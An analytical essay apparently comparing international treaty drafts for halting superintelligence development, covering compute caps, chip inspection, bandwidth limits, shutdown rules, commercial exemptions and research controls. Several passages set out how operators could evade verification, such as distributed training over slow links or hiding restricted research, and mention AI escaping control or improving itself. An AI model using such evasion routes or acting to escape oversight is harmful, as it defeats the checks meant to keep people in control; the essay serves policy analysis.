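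Newer training methods narrow this gap. In DiLoCo, a method for training across distant sites, each group of chips trains alone for many steps before the groups combine their changes. Scher and Thiergart think this could make exchanges 100 times less frequent and that compression could make each one 100 times smaller. Training would then need about 13 megabytes per second of bandwidth, only 150 times as much as inference. This estimate is rough because it multiplies results from different experiments, some of them on small models. But the limit they suggest, 125 kilobytes per second, would still slow such training about a hundredfold.

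At that speed, however, loading Llama onto a group of chips would take 75 days, so operators would occasionally need a fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheat could use that connection to combine training updates from separate groups. Each group would have to train alone for about 28,000 steps between connections, while the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite went up to 500. This makes such cheating difficult today, but inspectors should still check the data sent over the fast connection.

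MIRI's low cap causes a bigger problem because a single group of chips can exceed it on its own. At MIRI's assumed speed, 128 H100s would reach the hard cap of 10^24 FLOP in 91 days and the post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP in nine. A group of 16 would need two years to reach the hard cap, and 16 chips are enough to run Llama 3.1. But larger models might need larger groups, which inspectors would have to monitor in another way.

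Bandwidth limits are also less effective against reinforcement learning. Many groups of chips could generate practice answers and send the text over slow links to a single group that updates the model. Scher and Thiergart concede that the limits wouldn't prevent training in which most of the computation goes into generating data. The limits could also block legitimate uses, since images and video need far more bandwidth than text.

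### Which methods are ready?

The development times in the table are estimates that Scher and Thiergart published in November 2024. Each is the time needed once work starts, so a method isn't necessarily ready just because two years have passed.

| Method | What it can show | What it needs | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Whether the registered chips are there | Entry to the building | Under 1 year |
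| Reading code | What the operator says is running | Access to secret code | Little or none |
| Workload declarations | What the operator claims to have run | Detailed records | Under 1 year |
| Power and network patterns | Whether the work has changed | Sensors and temporary access to code | Under 2 years |
| Slow links | That groups can't easily train together | New network equipment and cameras | Under 2 years |
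| Reruns | Whether declared work happened | A computer both sides trust | 1 to 5 years |
| Secure processor beside the chip | What the chip is doing | Tamper-proof enclosures | 2 to 5 years |

Later work gives little reason to shorten the estimates for the advanced methods. Baker and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that, without substantial research progress, states could probably get around both on-chip mechanisms and external devices. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure on-chip mechanisms since an estimate published in early 2024.

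The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy tools, have tried out one part of the technology. They used security features already present in some chips to run safety tests while keeping each side's information confidential. The partners wanted the trial to work, whereas inspectors would have to expect a state to attack the system.

Inspectors could interview a site's staff much sooner. Baker and colleagues count interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence among the methods that need little preparation. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret run on a small part of a large data centre might involve only a few people.

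### What the other drafts specify

The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of the inspection methods in four of the drafts, except in the last row. They list no kill switch for the Pause Button framework, but Al Ramiah and colleagues describe hardware that could shut down a large cluster remotely or automatically.

| Method | MIRI draft | *A Narrow Path* | *Keep the Future Human* | Pause Button |
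|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tamper-proof cameras | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Measurements or on-chip checks | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reruns of declared work | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cryptographic proof of training | No | No | Yes | No |
| Limits on links between chips | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kill switch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*A Narrow Path* would send inspectors but includes none of the listed methods for determining what the chips are doing. This is less serious because its cap is high. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s for almost four months, and an inspector who could read the code would probably notice it. *Keep the Future Human* relies on secure hardware instead of the inspectors used in the other three drafts, so it has no obvious way to check a site until that hardware exists.

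The Pause Button framework would use "fixed sets", in which a chip can exchange data quickly only with a few assigned partners. Its chips would also need regularly renewed licences, so an authority could stop a chip by not renewing its licence. Koopmanschap and Barten also review a 2025 study by Harack and colleagues, which combines methods much as MIRI's draft does. The study uses cryptographic proofs where MIRI would rerun the work.

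The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require tests of models and audits of developers. This avoids most of the difficulty of monitoring chips, but a developer could hide a model from the auditors.

### Switching the chips off

If the technical body decides that its methods can't give enough assurance about a site, MIRI's draft requires the operator to switch the AI chips off. Inspectors would then make sure that they stay off. Checking that chips are off is much easier than working out what running chips are doing, because inspectors can disconnect the main and backup power and look for heat. The possible need for a shutdown is one reason the drafters want AI chips kept apart from other computers, since cutting the power to a mixed data centre could also take down a bank's payment system.

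Koopmanschap and Barten consider MIRI's methods technically sufficient, largely because sites can be shut down if everything else fails. But they don't analyse the commercial and political obstacles, which would be considerable. At MIRI's price for computing time, 100,000 idle H100s would cost about $8.6 million a day. The drafters expect that sites will need either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown until remote methods mature, so a shortage of trained inspectors could close data centres that comply with the agreement.

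The draft doesn't define how much assurance is enough, or what an operator must do to restart. The United States and China could each veto a shutdown in their own country, as they could an order to pause a training run. It would be safer to make shutdown automatic when a site fails specified checks, with a deadline for reviewing each case.

MIRI's draft also mentions chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely if the United States and China both agreed. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend that several parties approve any use of such a switch, because one government could otherwise use it to sabotage another's computers. Requiring both countries to agree would also let either one block the use of the switch to stop its own violation.

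### Military and intelligence sites

Armed forces and intelligence agencies also own large clusters, some of which are unrelated to AI. MIRI's draft would allow lighter inspection at such sites, with more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. Scher and colleagues think this would make the agreement easier to accept, but acknowledge that it could hurt the agreement if other countries see it as unfair.

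The objection is reasonable. A commercial operator in Brazil might have foreign inspectors in the building every day, while a more powerful cluster at an American or Chinese military base was monitored only by sensors. The exception would most benefit states with large armed forces and intelligence services, and it would give a government that wanted to cheat an obvious place to do so.

Scher and Thiergart argue for acting soon because physical access can substitute for immature technology. At a sensitive site, however, inspectors would have less access and would depend more on that technology. If the technical body then lacked assurance, the power-off rule would apply, since the draft has no exemption for military sites. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to switch off an intelligence agency's computers for that reason.

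Under the draft, inspection should also depend on how likely a cluster is to be used for AI. A military cluster full of AI chips would be both sensitive and well suited to forbidden training, and the draft doesn't specify whether sensitivity or likely AI use takes priority. States could reduce the problem by keeping AI chips out of their most secret sites, or by keeping each sensitive cluster small enough that it would take years to reach the hard cap. For MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, that means about 16 H100s, the size at which registration begins.

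## Which commercial uses of AI chips may continue?

Five of the six drafts would let companies keep selling access to existing AI models. They differ over how much a company may change a model, how fast it may run one, and who pays if the model causes harm. The exception, the 2023 treaty by Miotti and Wasil, would outlaw the use of any system above 10^24 FLOP.

Under MIRI's draft, a company keeps its chips and may run any model that existed when the agreement took effect, as long as the chips are at a monitored site. Scher and colleagues give running existing versions of ChatGPT as an example of a legitimate use. Customers in countries outside the agreement could still rent chips in member countries, under the same monitoring. If this proved too permissive, members could ban the rentals and stop people in non-member countries from using AI models online.

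Companies could also train without approval as long as each run stayed below 10^22 FLOP. That would let them train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 on about 45 billion tokens, or more than 30 billion words, which is more than enough to teach it recent news. They could also write better instructions for the model or connect it to a search engine, since neither changes its parameters. So the product could keep improving for a while even if the underlying model barely changed.

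### Exemptions for particular uses

Article IV of MIRI's draft lets the technical body grant carve-outs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and anything else the body's head considers safe. The United States and China can each veto a carve-out. A carve-out can create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, or it can permit runs above the hard cap under the body's oversight. The article sets no upper limit on those larger runs.

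The scope of each carve-out therefore depends on how the technical body defines its category. Developers can build driving software on top of a general model that understands video and language. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on most of the web's text and video might produce a general model that can also drive, and its developer could call the run a self-driving project. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human defines narrow AI as AI specifically designed and trained for a fixed and limited set of tasks. The technical body could adopt a similar test and limit the training data under each carve-out to what the task needs.

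### Limits on running a model

Keep the Future Human adds a speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, equal to about 101,000 H100s at full speed. Reports on models that run faster than 10^18 FLOP/s would have to include estimates of the energy used and money spent to produce each output.

Aguirre measures speed as the computation behind the next output, divided by the time since the last one. This measure combines the computation of model copies that pass work to one another, but not that of separate conversations, because nothing in one conversation affects the others. The distinction makes sense, since a million AIs working on one project could do far more damage than a million answering unrelated questions. But the Keep the Future Human appendix also suggests using the total speed of the cluster as a shortcut, which would count all the conversations together. A chatbot company with 150,000 H100s in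 one cluster would then break the limit just by having many customers, so a regulator would need the full definition.

Aguirre also proposes strict liability for companies whose AI is autonomous, general and highly capable. A victim could recover the full damages from any one of the companies responsible, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A company could return to ordinary liability, under which the victim usually has to prove fault, if it convinced an agency or an accredited auditor that its AI lacks one of these properties. The AI would have to be weak (below expert level), narrow, or passive (able to do very little without a person's direct involvement). The passive exemption would be hard to claim for an open model, because the AI has to stay passive even after modest changes, and anyone can download an open model and connect it to other software.

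ControlAI would restrict what a model does while it runs. Its brief would ban AI systems from using outside networks where the regulator considers the design unsafe, even if somebody has authorised the access. Read literally, its ban on AI systems that improve or develop other AI would also stop a programmer from using a coding assistant to build a spam filter that learns from examples. *A Narrow Path* limits the ban to AI that comes from mathematical optimisation, excluding software that people write by hand. This version would still cover the assistant and the spam filter, because both come from optimisation.

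The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would exempt existing AI and future single-task systems, but it is less clear whether an existing model stays exempt after a company modifies it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that researchers disagree about whether a computation threshold should count post-training and inference or only pre-training. The Pause Button framework is mainly about training, but it lists restrictions on running models as a possible use of modified hardware, so a chip with such controls could stop a chatbot as well as a training run.

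### Four businesses

Four invented examples show how these rules might work in practice. A chatbot company uses 2,000 H100s to run a model trained in 2025 with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A fine-tuning firm with 32 H100s adapts an open 70-billion-parameter model for law firms and hospitals. That model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A carmaker with 1,000 H100s trains a driving model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A weather centre uses its 2,000 H100s mostly to simulate the atmosphere, but it also trains an AI forecasting model with 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

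| Draft | Chatbot company | Fine-tuning firm | Carmaker | Weather centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Monitored, but free to run its model | Monitored, but free to do each job | Needs a carve-out | Monitored, and the AI model needs approval |
| 2023 treaty | Model banned | Open model banned | Model banned | AI model needs safeguards |
| ControlAI's plans | Licence for the site | Licence if the changes add capability | Licence for the site | Licence for the site |
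| Keep the Future Human | Reports, remote permission, safety case and audits | Possibly a safety case | Probably a safety case and audits | Remote permission, possibly a safety case |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Exempt as existing AI | Unclear | Exempt as single-task AI | Exempt as single-task AI |
| Pause Button framework | Depends on the hardware controls | Free at the example limit | Free at the example limit | Free at the example limit |

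**The chatbot company** faces fairly light rules under MIRI's draft. Inspectors watch the site, but nobody has to approve the model or what customers ask it. Aguirre's plan requires more. The company's model is general, and by 2025 the best models also matched experts at many tasks. *Keep the Future Human* lists OpenAI's o3 as an example of expert-level intelligence. A model with both properties needs independent audits and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low. National authorities would have to approve these wherever customers can use the model. If the model can also act as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself, the rules could be much stricter, and the company must guarantee a limit on the risk and add an off switch that nobody can remove.

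ControlAI's brief would require a compute licence for the company's site, which runs at about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The brief doesn't specify whether a model already trained with more than 10^25 FLOP needs a retroactive training licence.

**The fine-tuning firm** runs jobs that are each far below MIRI's permission threshold. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of a customer's documents takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or under four hours on 32 H100s, and costs about $420 at MIRI's price. But if the firm secretly ran 24 of these jobs one after another on the same copy of the model, their total would exceed the threshold. Inspectors would therefore have to check that each job started from the original model. The firm could make this possible without revealing customers' documents by recording a digital fingerprint of the parameters before and after every job.

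ControlAI's brief would automatically approve licences only for applications that don't significantly increase a model's capabilities. A firm that makes an open model better at law or medicine might not qualify, and its own advertising might count against it. But the brief requires this licence only for applications of a licensed model, so the firm wouldn't need one if its open model is below the licensing threshold. By contrast, *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for any change that adds capability.

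**The carmaker** needs a carve-out because its training run is three times MIRI's hard cap. Self-driving vehicles are on the list, but the United States and China compete in this industry, and each could veto a carve-out for the other's carmakers. Without one, the carmaker would have to cut the run by two-thirds and still get approval from both countries' inspectors.

The computers inside the cars are a bigger problem. MIRI's draft counts chips designed mainly for running AI as AI chips, and the carve-outs in Article IV cover only training. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, so the carmaker couldn't export its cars to those countries. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving cars anywhere. If each car's computer were a tenth as fast as an H100, 161 cars in one car park would be a covered cluster, because chips in the same place count as one cluster.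 The annex that defines AI chips could solve this by excluding slow chips sealed into products.

Aguirre's rules are more favorable to the carmaker, but they are not entirely consistent. *Keep the Future Human* gives self-driving cars as an example of narrow AI that would stay under existing regulation and ordinary liability. But under the essay's tiers, a car that drives as well as an expert is strong in both autonomy and intelligence, so it would need registration, audits and a safety case.

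**The weather centre** mostly solves equations for the movement of air, heat and water. This work adjusts no AI parameters, so the training limits don't apply. MIRI's draft still requires the centre to register its supercomputer, as it does for every supercomputer, but inspection could be light if the technical body thinks the cluster is unlikely to run AI.

Article VII also lets the technical body restrict the number formats that chips use. Physical simulations generally need 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, while AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Inspectors could lock the centre's chips to the longer formats, which would make AI training much slower without hindering the simulations. The centre's own AI forecasting model would also slow down, so it would make sense to run it on a small separate cluster.

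Training the forecasting model would take the full cluster less than three hours, but American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve it first. Scher and colleagues want to encourage climate modelling but don't list weather forecasting among their exemptions, so the centre would have to ask the head of the technical body for one. It would also need an exemption from the rule that chips must be switched off when inspectors can't verify their use. That rule makes no exception for essential services, so a dispute over a broken camera could leave a country without storm warnings.

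Two of the other plans would also regulate the centre because of its hardware. ControlAI's plan would require it to have a compute licence. Under Aguirre's plan, a remote governor would have to keep renewing the cluster's permission to compute, even for weather simulations.

### What it could cost

At worst, MIRI's draft could cost industry roughly $1.7 billion of computing time a day, or $630 billion a year, which is around half a percent of world output. This assumes that all of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents are switched off, and uses MIRI's rental price of about $86 a day for an H100. The estimate excludes customers' losses, which could be much larger.

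The intended version of the agreement would cause far smaller losses, because most chips would keep running. Developers could use their training chips to serve customers instead, which would probably lower the price of computing time. That would help the weather centre and hurt data centre owners, who borrowed and built expecting ever larger models. The biggest loss would be whatever those larger models could have done for medicine, science and everyday work, which nobody can reliably estimate.

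The drafters reply that the alternative is worse. They point out that governments impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries for risks hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction. They also rejected destroying the world's AI chips. That would give everyone more time to react to a violation, but Scher and colleagues didn't think the extra time was clearly worth losing the benefits of existing AI. Their reply is convincing if the risk is anywhere near 10%, but it doesn't show that each rule is justified. The restrictions on chips in cars would do little to reduce the risk from AI.

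### Is it safe to leave existing models running?

MIRI's draft agreement permits running existing models because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running the models of the time didn't obviously seem likely to bring superintelligence much closer. Permitting this made inspection simpler, because checking that nobody is training a new AI is much easier than checking what an existing one is working on.

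That judgement becomes less reliable as models improve. By 2025, some large technology companies claimed that AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can do AI research by itself, it might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

Well before that point, a model could speed up research by writing code, running experiments and finding bugs for researchers who supply the ideas, even if it rarely has a good idea of its own. The speed-up is what matters for MIRI's purposes. As an illustration, if better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability ninefold a year instead of threefold, a model that once took 10^27 FLOP to train would fit under MIRI's hard cap in about three years instead of six. Progress would be slower if researchers couldn't run large tests.

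AI assistance also weakens MIRI's plan for catching illegal research, which depends on few people having the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. At the reading speed that Scher and Thiergart calculated for Llama 3.1, the chatbot company's 2,000 H100s could process enough text for about 6,000 copies of that model working at 100 tokens a second each. The actual number would be lower because models write more slowly than they read, and a copy of Llama can't replace a good researcher. But a violator with a better model would need far fewer human accomplices, so fewer people could report the violation.

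The August 2025 judgement was about the models of that time. MIRI's draft would also let people run any newer model that existed when the agreement took effect, so someone would first have to check whether the judgement still held for the newest ones.

### What the drafts would have to add

In its 2026 summary of the agreement, MIRI says that sites must shut down unless they can confirm that their chips aren't used for prohibited training or research. Once a model can do useful AI research, any chip that runs it might be used for prohibited research. Counting chips and slowing the links between them can't rule that out. Under a strict reading of the rule, the chatbot company would then have to shut down, even though the drafters want to keep it open. The technical body could lower its standard of proof, but it would be better to resolve this in the text of the agreement.

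One solution would be to sort existing models by ability instead of date. The technical body could test whether each model speeds up AI research and publish a list of those anyone may run freely. Most 2025 models would probably qualify. More capable models could run only at sites that also monitor how people use them. This restriction wouldn't work well for open models, because people have already downloaded them, but anyone running many copies would still need a lot of chips.

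Monitoring use is difficult. Many AI companies already screen conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, though Scher and colleagues aren't sure how thorough the screening is. AI research would be harder to spot, because code for training a language model looks much like code for a harmless statistical program. Inspectors would also have to avoid reading millions of private conversations.

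Most users could escape this scrutiny if the rules applied only to heavy use. Aguirre's speed limit is a good starting point because it counts cooperating copies together, but 10^20 FLOP/s is far too high for this purpose. It would allow about 1.2 million cooperating copies of Llama 3.1 at 100 tokens a second each. A limit equal to MIRI's 16 H100-equivalents would allow fewer than 200. Providers would have to identify any customer who wanted more, much as ControlAI would require data centres to do, and find out what the copies were doing. Some customers would open several accounts to evade the limit, so providers would also have to look for accounts that worked together.

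MIRI's draft would need a way to tighten such a limit quickly, because the emergency power it gives the head of its technical body doesn't cover inference. The Conditional treaty would have to stop exempting existing models that can do AI research. ControlAI's proposal already bans AI from improving AI, but its brief doesn't explain how a regulator would detect a violation.

Limits on customers would also miss research inside AI companies. A developer's researchers can run their own models on chips the company controls, without an account with an outside provider. Inspectors would have to start with developers' internal use. Monitoring these companies is more practical than monitoring the public because there are only a few of them, but it requires deciding which research their staff and models may still do.

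## Which AI research may continue, and who may exceed the cap?

MIRI's draft restricts research by subject, so the same rules apply whether a professor, a company engineer or an AI model does the work. Article VIII covers research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This includes better ways of training general-purpose models, if they would greatly increase capability or greatly reduce the computation needed. It also includes methods for training outside monitored sites, better ways of making AI chips, and faster or more efficient chip designs. More efficient chips would make a hidden data centre harder to find because it would use less electricity.

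The draft allows and encourages AI work on specific applications, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. Its examples include drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots built for particular tasks.

### Controlled and banned research

The technical body's Research Controls division, in which every member state has a representative, sorts restricted research into two classes. Controlled research may continue, but governments must monitor it and let the division review it. Banned research must stop, and states may not support it elsewhere by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. In an example from Scher and colleagues, a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and all three governments would be responsible for stopping the work.

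The draft doesn't specify what separates banned research from controlled research. The division decides, answers researchers' questions and can move the boundary later. The head of the technical body can also move it using the thirty-day emergency power. The ordinary procedure is less clear, because Article VIII refers to the procedure in Article III, but Article III doesn't list Article VIII among the articles whose details the technical body may change. This is probably an oversight, but a company whose work had just become illegal could use it to contest the change.

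Article VIII of MIRI's earlier website draft, published for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, as well as training methods designed for consumer hardware. Read literally, it could cover a student's rule-based chess program. The November 2025 report is narrower and restricts other approaches, such as brain-inspired AI, only if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

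### The approved list

Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on the approved list, which keeps new methods out of them. The list also helps inspectors detect illegal research, because an unlisted method in a company's code suggests that someone has been developing it. Developers don't have to keep to the list below 10^22 FLOP, but the research rules have no minimum size, so a doctoral student could comply with every training limit and still do banned research on a laptop.

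Inspectors can apply a list of permitted methods more easily than a list of forbidden ones, since they don't have to judge whether an unfamiliar method is dangerous, but harmless new methods have to wait until they are added to the list. A list that simply permits "reinforcement learning" could let a developer hide a major advance under that name, while one that specifies every setting would make routine adjustments illegal.

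### Why a cap on computation isn't enough

Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their argument for doing it here has five steps:

1. An AI model's capability depends on how much computation goes into training it and on how well the algorithms use that computation.
2. A cap on training limits only the computation.
3. If research continues, algorithms will keep improving, so models trained under the cap will become more capable.
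4. To prevent that, the authority would have to keep lowering its limits, until it was monitoring home computers. That might be impossible, and the drafters think it would be wrong in any case.
5. An agreement meant to hold AI capability down for decades therefore has to restrict research too.

The third step is the most open to doubt, because a cap would slow research by ruling out large experiments. The drafters point out that people learn from far less data than today's models need, so algorithms much better than today's probably exist. This doesn't show how quickly anyone would find them. Their stronger point is that progress can come in sudden jumps, or from a different kind of AI that needs little computation. A cap that allows for gradual progress would not protect against either.

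The need for research limits therefore depends on how long the agreement has to last. For a pause of a year or two, governments could probably manage with a low cap and regular cuts to it. Over the decades that MIRI has in mind, a cap seems unlikely to work without research limits. The limits wouldn't have to be perfect. If they slowed the yearly reduction in the computation needed to train a given model from threefold to 1.2-fold, a model that once needed 10^27 FLOP would fit under MIRI's cap after about 38 years instead of six.

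### Checking on researchers

Under Article IX, each state needs an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, runs a secure channel for reporting restricted discoveries that people make by accident, and penalises violations. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

American and Chinese officials would carry out international checks by interviewing people who have worked on restricted topics or work in related fields. They could also monitor where these people work and place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. *Article IX* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft also included monitoring researchers' "whereabouts", but the later report dropped this provision.

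Whether this is practical depends on how many people officials have to follow. Scher and colleagues think that a few hundred of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies are critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and at least several million have basic technical knowledge of AI. If a pair of interviewers can see two people a day for 200 days a year, and each person has two interviews a year, one pair can cover 200 people. The company staff would then need 25 pairs, the conference attendees 350, and ten million people with basic knowledge 50,000. Officials could follow the first two groups, but not everyone with basic knowledge who might have a good idea.

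A researcher can lie in an interview, so employment records may be more useful. Somebody would notice if forty engineers from the same laboratory joined an unknown company. The draft also lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. This protects researchers from foreign officials, but few would report their own government's secret project in front of one of its officials. Such reports would have to come through the separate channels for whistleblowers.

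The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would put many AI researchers out of work, and some of them would get offers from people who wanted to break it. Funding other jobs for them might work better than penalties. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

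The drafters admit that none of these methods would reliably catch a few people working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers. In a talk summarised in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), one of them also acknowledged that benign AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work.

### Where the boundary falls

The draft's wording leaves it unclear whether a lot of research would be allowed. Article VIII restricts training methods that would "significantly" increase capability or "dramatically" cut computation, but according to the notes, the ban must cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. A 10% saving is not dramatic, but ten methods that each save 10% would together cut the computation to 35% of the original, close to the threefold saving that the drafters assume for a whole year.

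The exemption for specific applications has a similar problem. General-purpose language models are now based on the transformer, which began as a design for machine translation. In 2017 its inventors could honestly have argued that they were working on a specific application. Scher and colleagues would have the Research Controls division settle such questions, much as an American agency decides which nuclear information is secret. But the division would have to identify designs like the transformer before anyone knew what they could do.

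Restrictions on teaching and publishing also conflict with scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even in a private office. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The least coercive precedent Scher and colleagues cite is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous genetic experiments. Those guidelines worked because biologists consented to them, whereas many AI researchers would object to MIRI's rules.

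The drafters concede that a government could abuse the power to track researchers, but argue that the current course is worse because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of it. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. This is a fair answer to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but less reassuring to a scientist whose government already monitors its critics and would now have a treaty that endorses tracking researchers.

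Article VIII may also hinder safety research. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, often involves changing how models are trained, and the article has no general exemption for it. An exemption would be risky, because safety methods can also increase capability. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) gives the example of a laboratory that wants to rely less on systems nobody understands, and so finds a way to get the same abilities from smaller models. If the method leaked, someone could apply it to the largest models and make them much more powerful.

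Under MIRI's draft, alignment researchers could still study any model that existed when the agreement took effect, including very large ones, but they mostly couldn't train new ones in new ways. Some AI companies hope to speed up alignment research by having AI do it. Scher and colleagues consider that an irresponsible gamble, since early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may not be trustworthy.

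### Banning AI that improves AI

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* proposes a ban on AI that improves other AI, but whether the ban applies depends on who does the work. One purpose of the ban is to prevent recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines this as a loop in which a system improves its own design, training or code, then uses the improved version to make further improvements.

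| Project | MIRI's research rules | *A Narrow Path*'s ban on AI improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer finds a way to train chatbots with a tenth of the computation | Restricted | Doesn't apply |
| An AI model finds the same method | Restricted | Banned |
| An AI model trains a spam filter with a standard method | Free | Banned |
| An engineer designs a more efficient AI chip | Restricted | Doesn't apply |
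| An engineer trains a model to read X-rays | Free | Doesn't apply |

ControlAI's ban avoids some of the difficulties with MIRI's proposal. It doesn't require anyone to predict how powerful a new method will be, and it lets human scientists publish what they like. But they can also keep making training more efficient, which gradually weakens the plan's cap of 10^27 FLOP. One reader of *A Narrow Path* called this the plan's main weakness.

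Another reader thought the ban would prevent few additional dangers and would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to matter. The reply on the plan's behalf was that the ban covers only mathematically optimised AI and so leaves most AI activity untouched. But a commenter then pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system come from optimisation. The ban would also disrupt current practice, since the Institute for Security and Technology reports that systems at the leading companies increasingly automate parts of their own development.

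### An alignment team with a new method

Suppose a university team has a new training method that should make a model's reasoning easier for people to inspect. The method has worked on tiny models, and the team now wants to train a new model with 8 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens, which takes 10^23 FLOP. The run would take 18 days on 64 H100s and cost about $100,000 at the price MIRI uses.

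MIRI's draft allows runs of this size with approval, but the team first has to find out whether its method counts as restricted research. Although the team doesn't intend to make models more capable, it can't rule that out before the run, so it would have to ask the Research Controls division.

Even if the division doesn't object, the run can't go ahead, because a new method isn't on the approved list. The team could ask for an exemption as a safety project, but the draft requires listed techniques for every run above 10^22 FLOP and makes no exception for exempted projects. The technical body would have to add the method to the list, and the United States or China could veto the addition.

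The team's best option is to run a trial just below 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the planned size, and submit the results. If the results are good and the technical body lists the method, every developer may use it, because the list names techniques and not users. If the method turned out to halve the cost of training, every developer would get that saving. It would be safer to let one team use an unlisted method once, at a monitored site, and decide about the list afterwards, but the draft doesn't provide for this.

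None of the other drafts lists approved techniques, so the method's novelty alone wouldn't stop the run. *A Narrow Path* could still create a problem for the run if the team had used an AI coding assistant to write its training program.

If the run succeeds, the team will want to know whether the method also works on much larger models, since many methods don't. A test with 10^25 FLOP would use ten times the compute MIRI's cap allows, so somebody would need permission to run it.

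### One laboratory above the cap

In 2023, two papers that Miotti co-wrote proposed giving permission to exceed the cap to a single international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches humans across all kinds of thinking.) Member states would forbid everyone else to train above a limit, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest setting at 10^24 FLOP. According to *Taking control*, the ban would free MAGIC's researchers from competition, so they could study how to control powerful AI without rushing.

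MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as the best of the time, such as GPT-4, and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. It would move slowly to stronger models only if it succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for new evidence. The laboratory would have no internet connection, and its staff would accept background checks and could go to prison for revealing secrets. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific results from AI built for single tasks.

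Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a single laboratory could slow safety research, which benefits from many groups trying different ideas. As an alternative, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be somewhat less secure. Security would be difficult even at one site. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people and stayed secret from the public from 1942 to 1946. But Soviet spies inside the project, such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the design of the bomb.

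*International Agreements on AI Safety* describes two similar proposals that also limit the laboratory. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would let a Joint AI Safety Laboratory train above 10^23 FLOP, but nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10^25. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a joint laboratory to work on AI whose risks are more than tolerable, and would forbid everyone, including the laboratory, to go beyond an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls exist. *A Narrow Path* also proposes a joint research project, called GUARD. One reader suggested that GUARD could sell shares and model subscriptions, but that would bring back much of the commercial pressure that a single laboratory is supposed to remove.

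The Conditional treaty rejects exemptions for an international institute, but it has no fixed cap, so such an institute could train a model of any size as long as it passed the same audits as a company. MIRI's draft is stricter. It exempts no laboratory from its cap, although the technical body could permit particular runs above it. Scher and colleagues mention a cautious, globally monitored AI project only as one possible condition for ending the agreement's restrictions. They would also want alignment researchers to have a record of solving problems over several years.

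### Can an exemption be safe?

Critics of MAGIC see a dilemma in any exemption from the cap. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is certainly safe, governments will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If the cap is high enough that nobody can be sure exceeding it is safe, an international laboratory can't safely exceed it either, because an AI that escapes control is just as dangerous whoever built it.

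The critics are probably right about what governments will want. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a group of "AI bridge powers" should build frontier models together to protect their sovereignty, economies and national security. It estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity. Countries that already feel left behind would not readily accept a cap that others may exceed. MAGIC would address this by offering every country membership and a share of the benefits. But for security reasons, only some members would take part in the most advanced research, and the others would have to trust them.

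This pressure would exist even without an exempt laboratory, because any cautious cap forbids some harmless training. But an exemption makes the cap much harder to justify to the public. A government that forbids training above the cap because it could kill everyone would also have to explain why one group may still do it.

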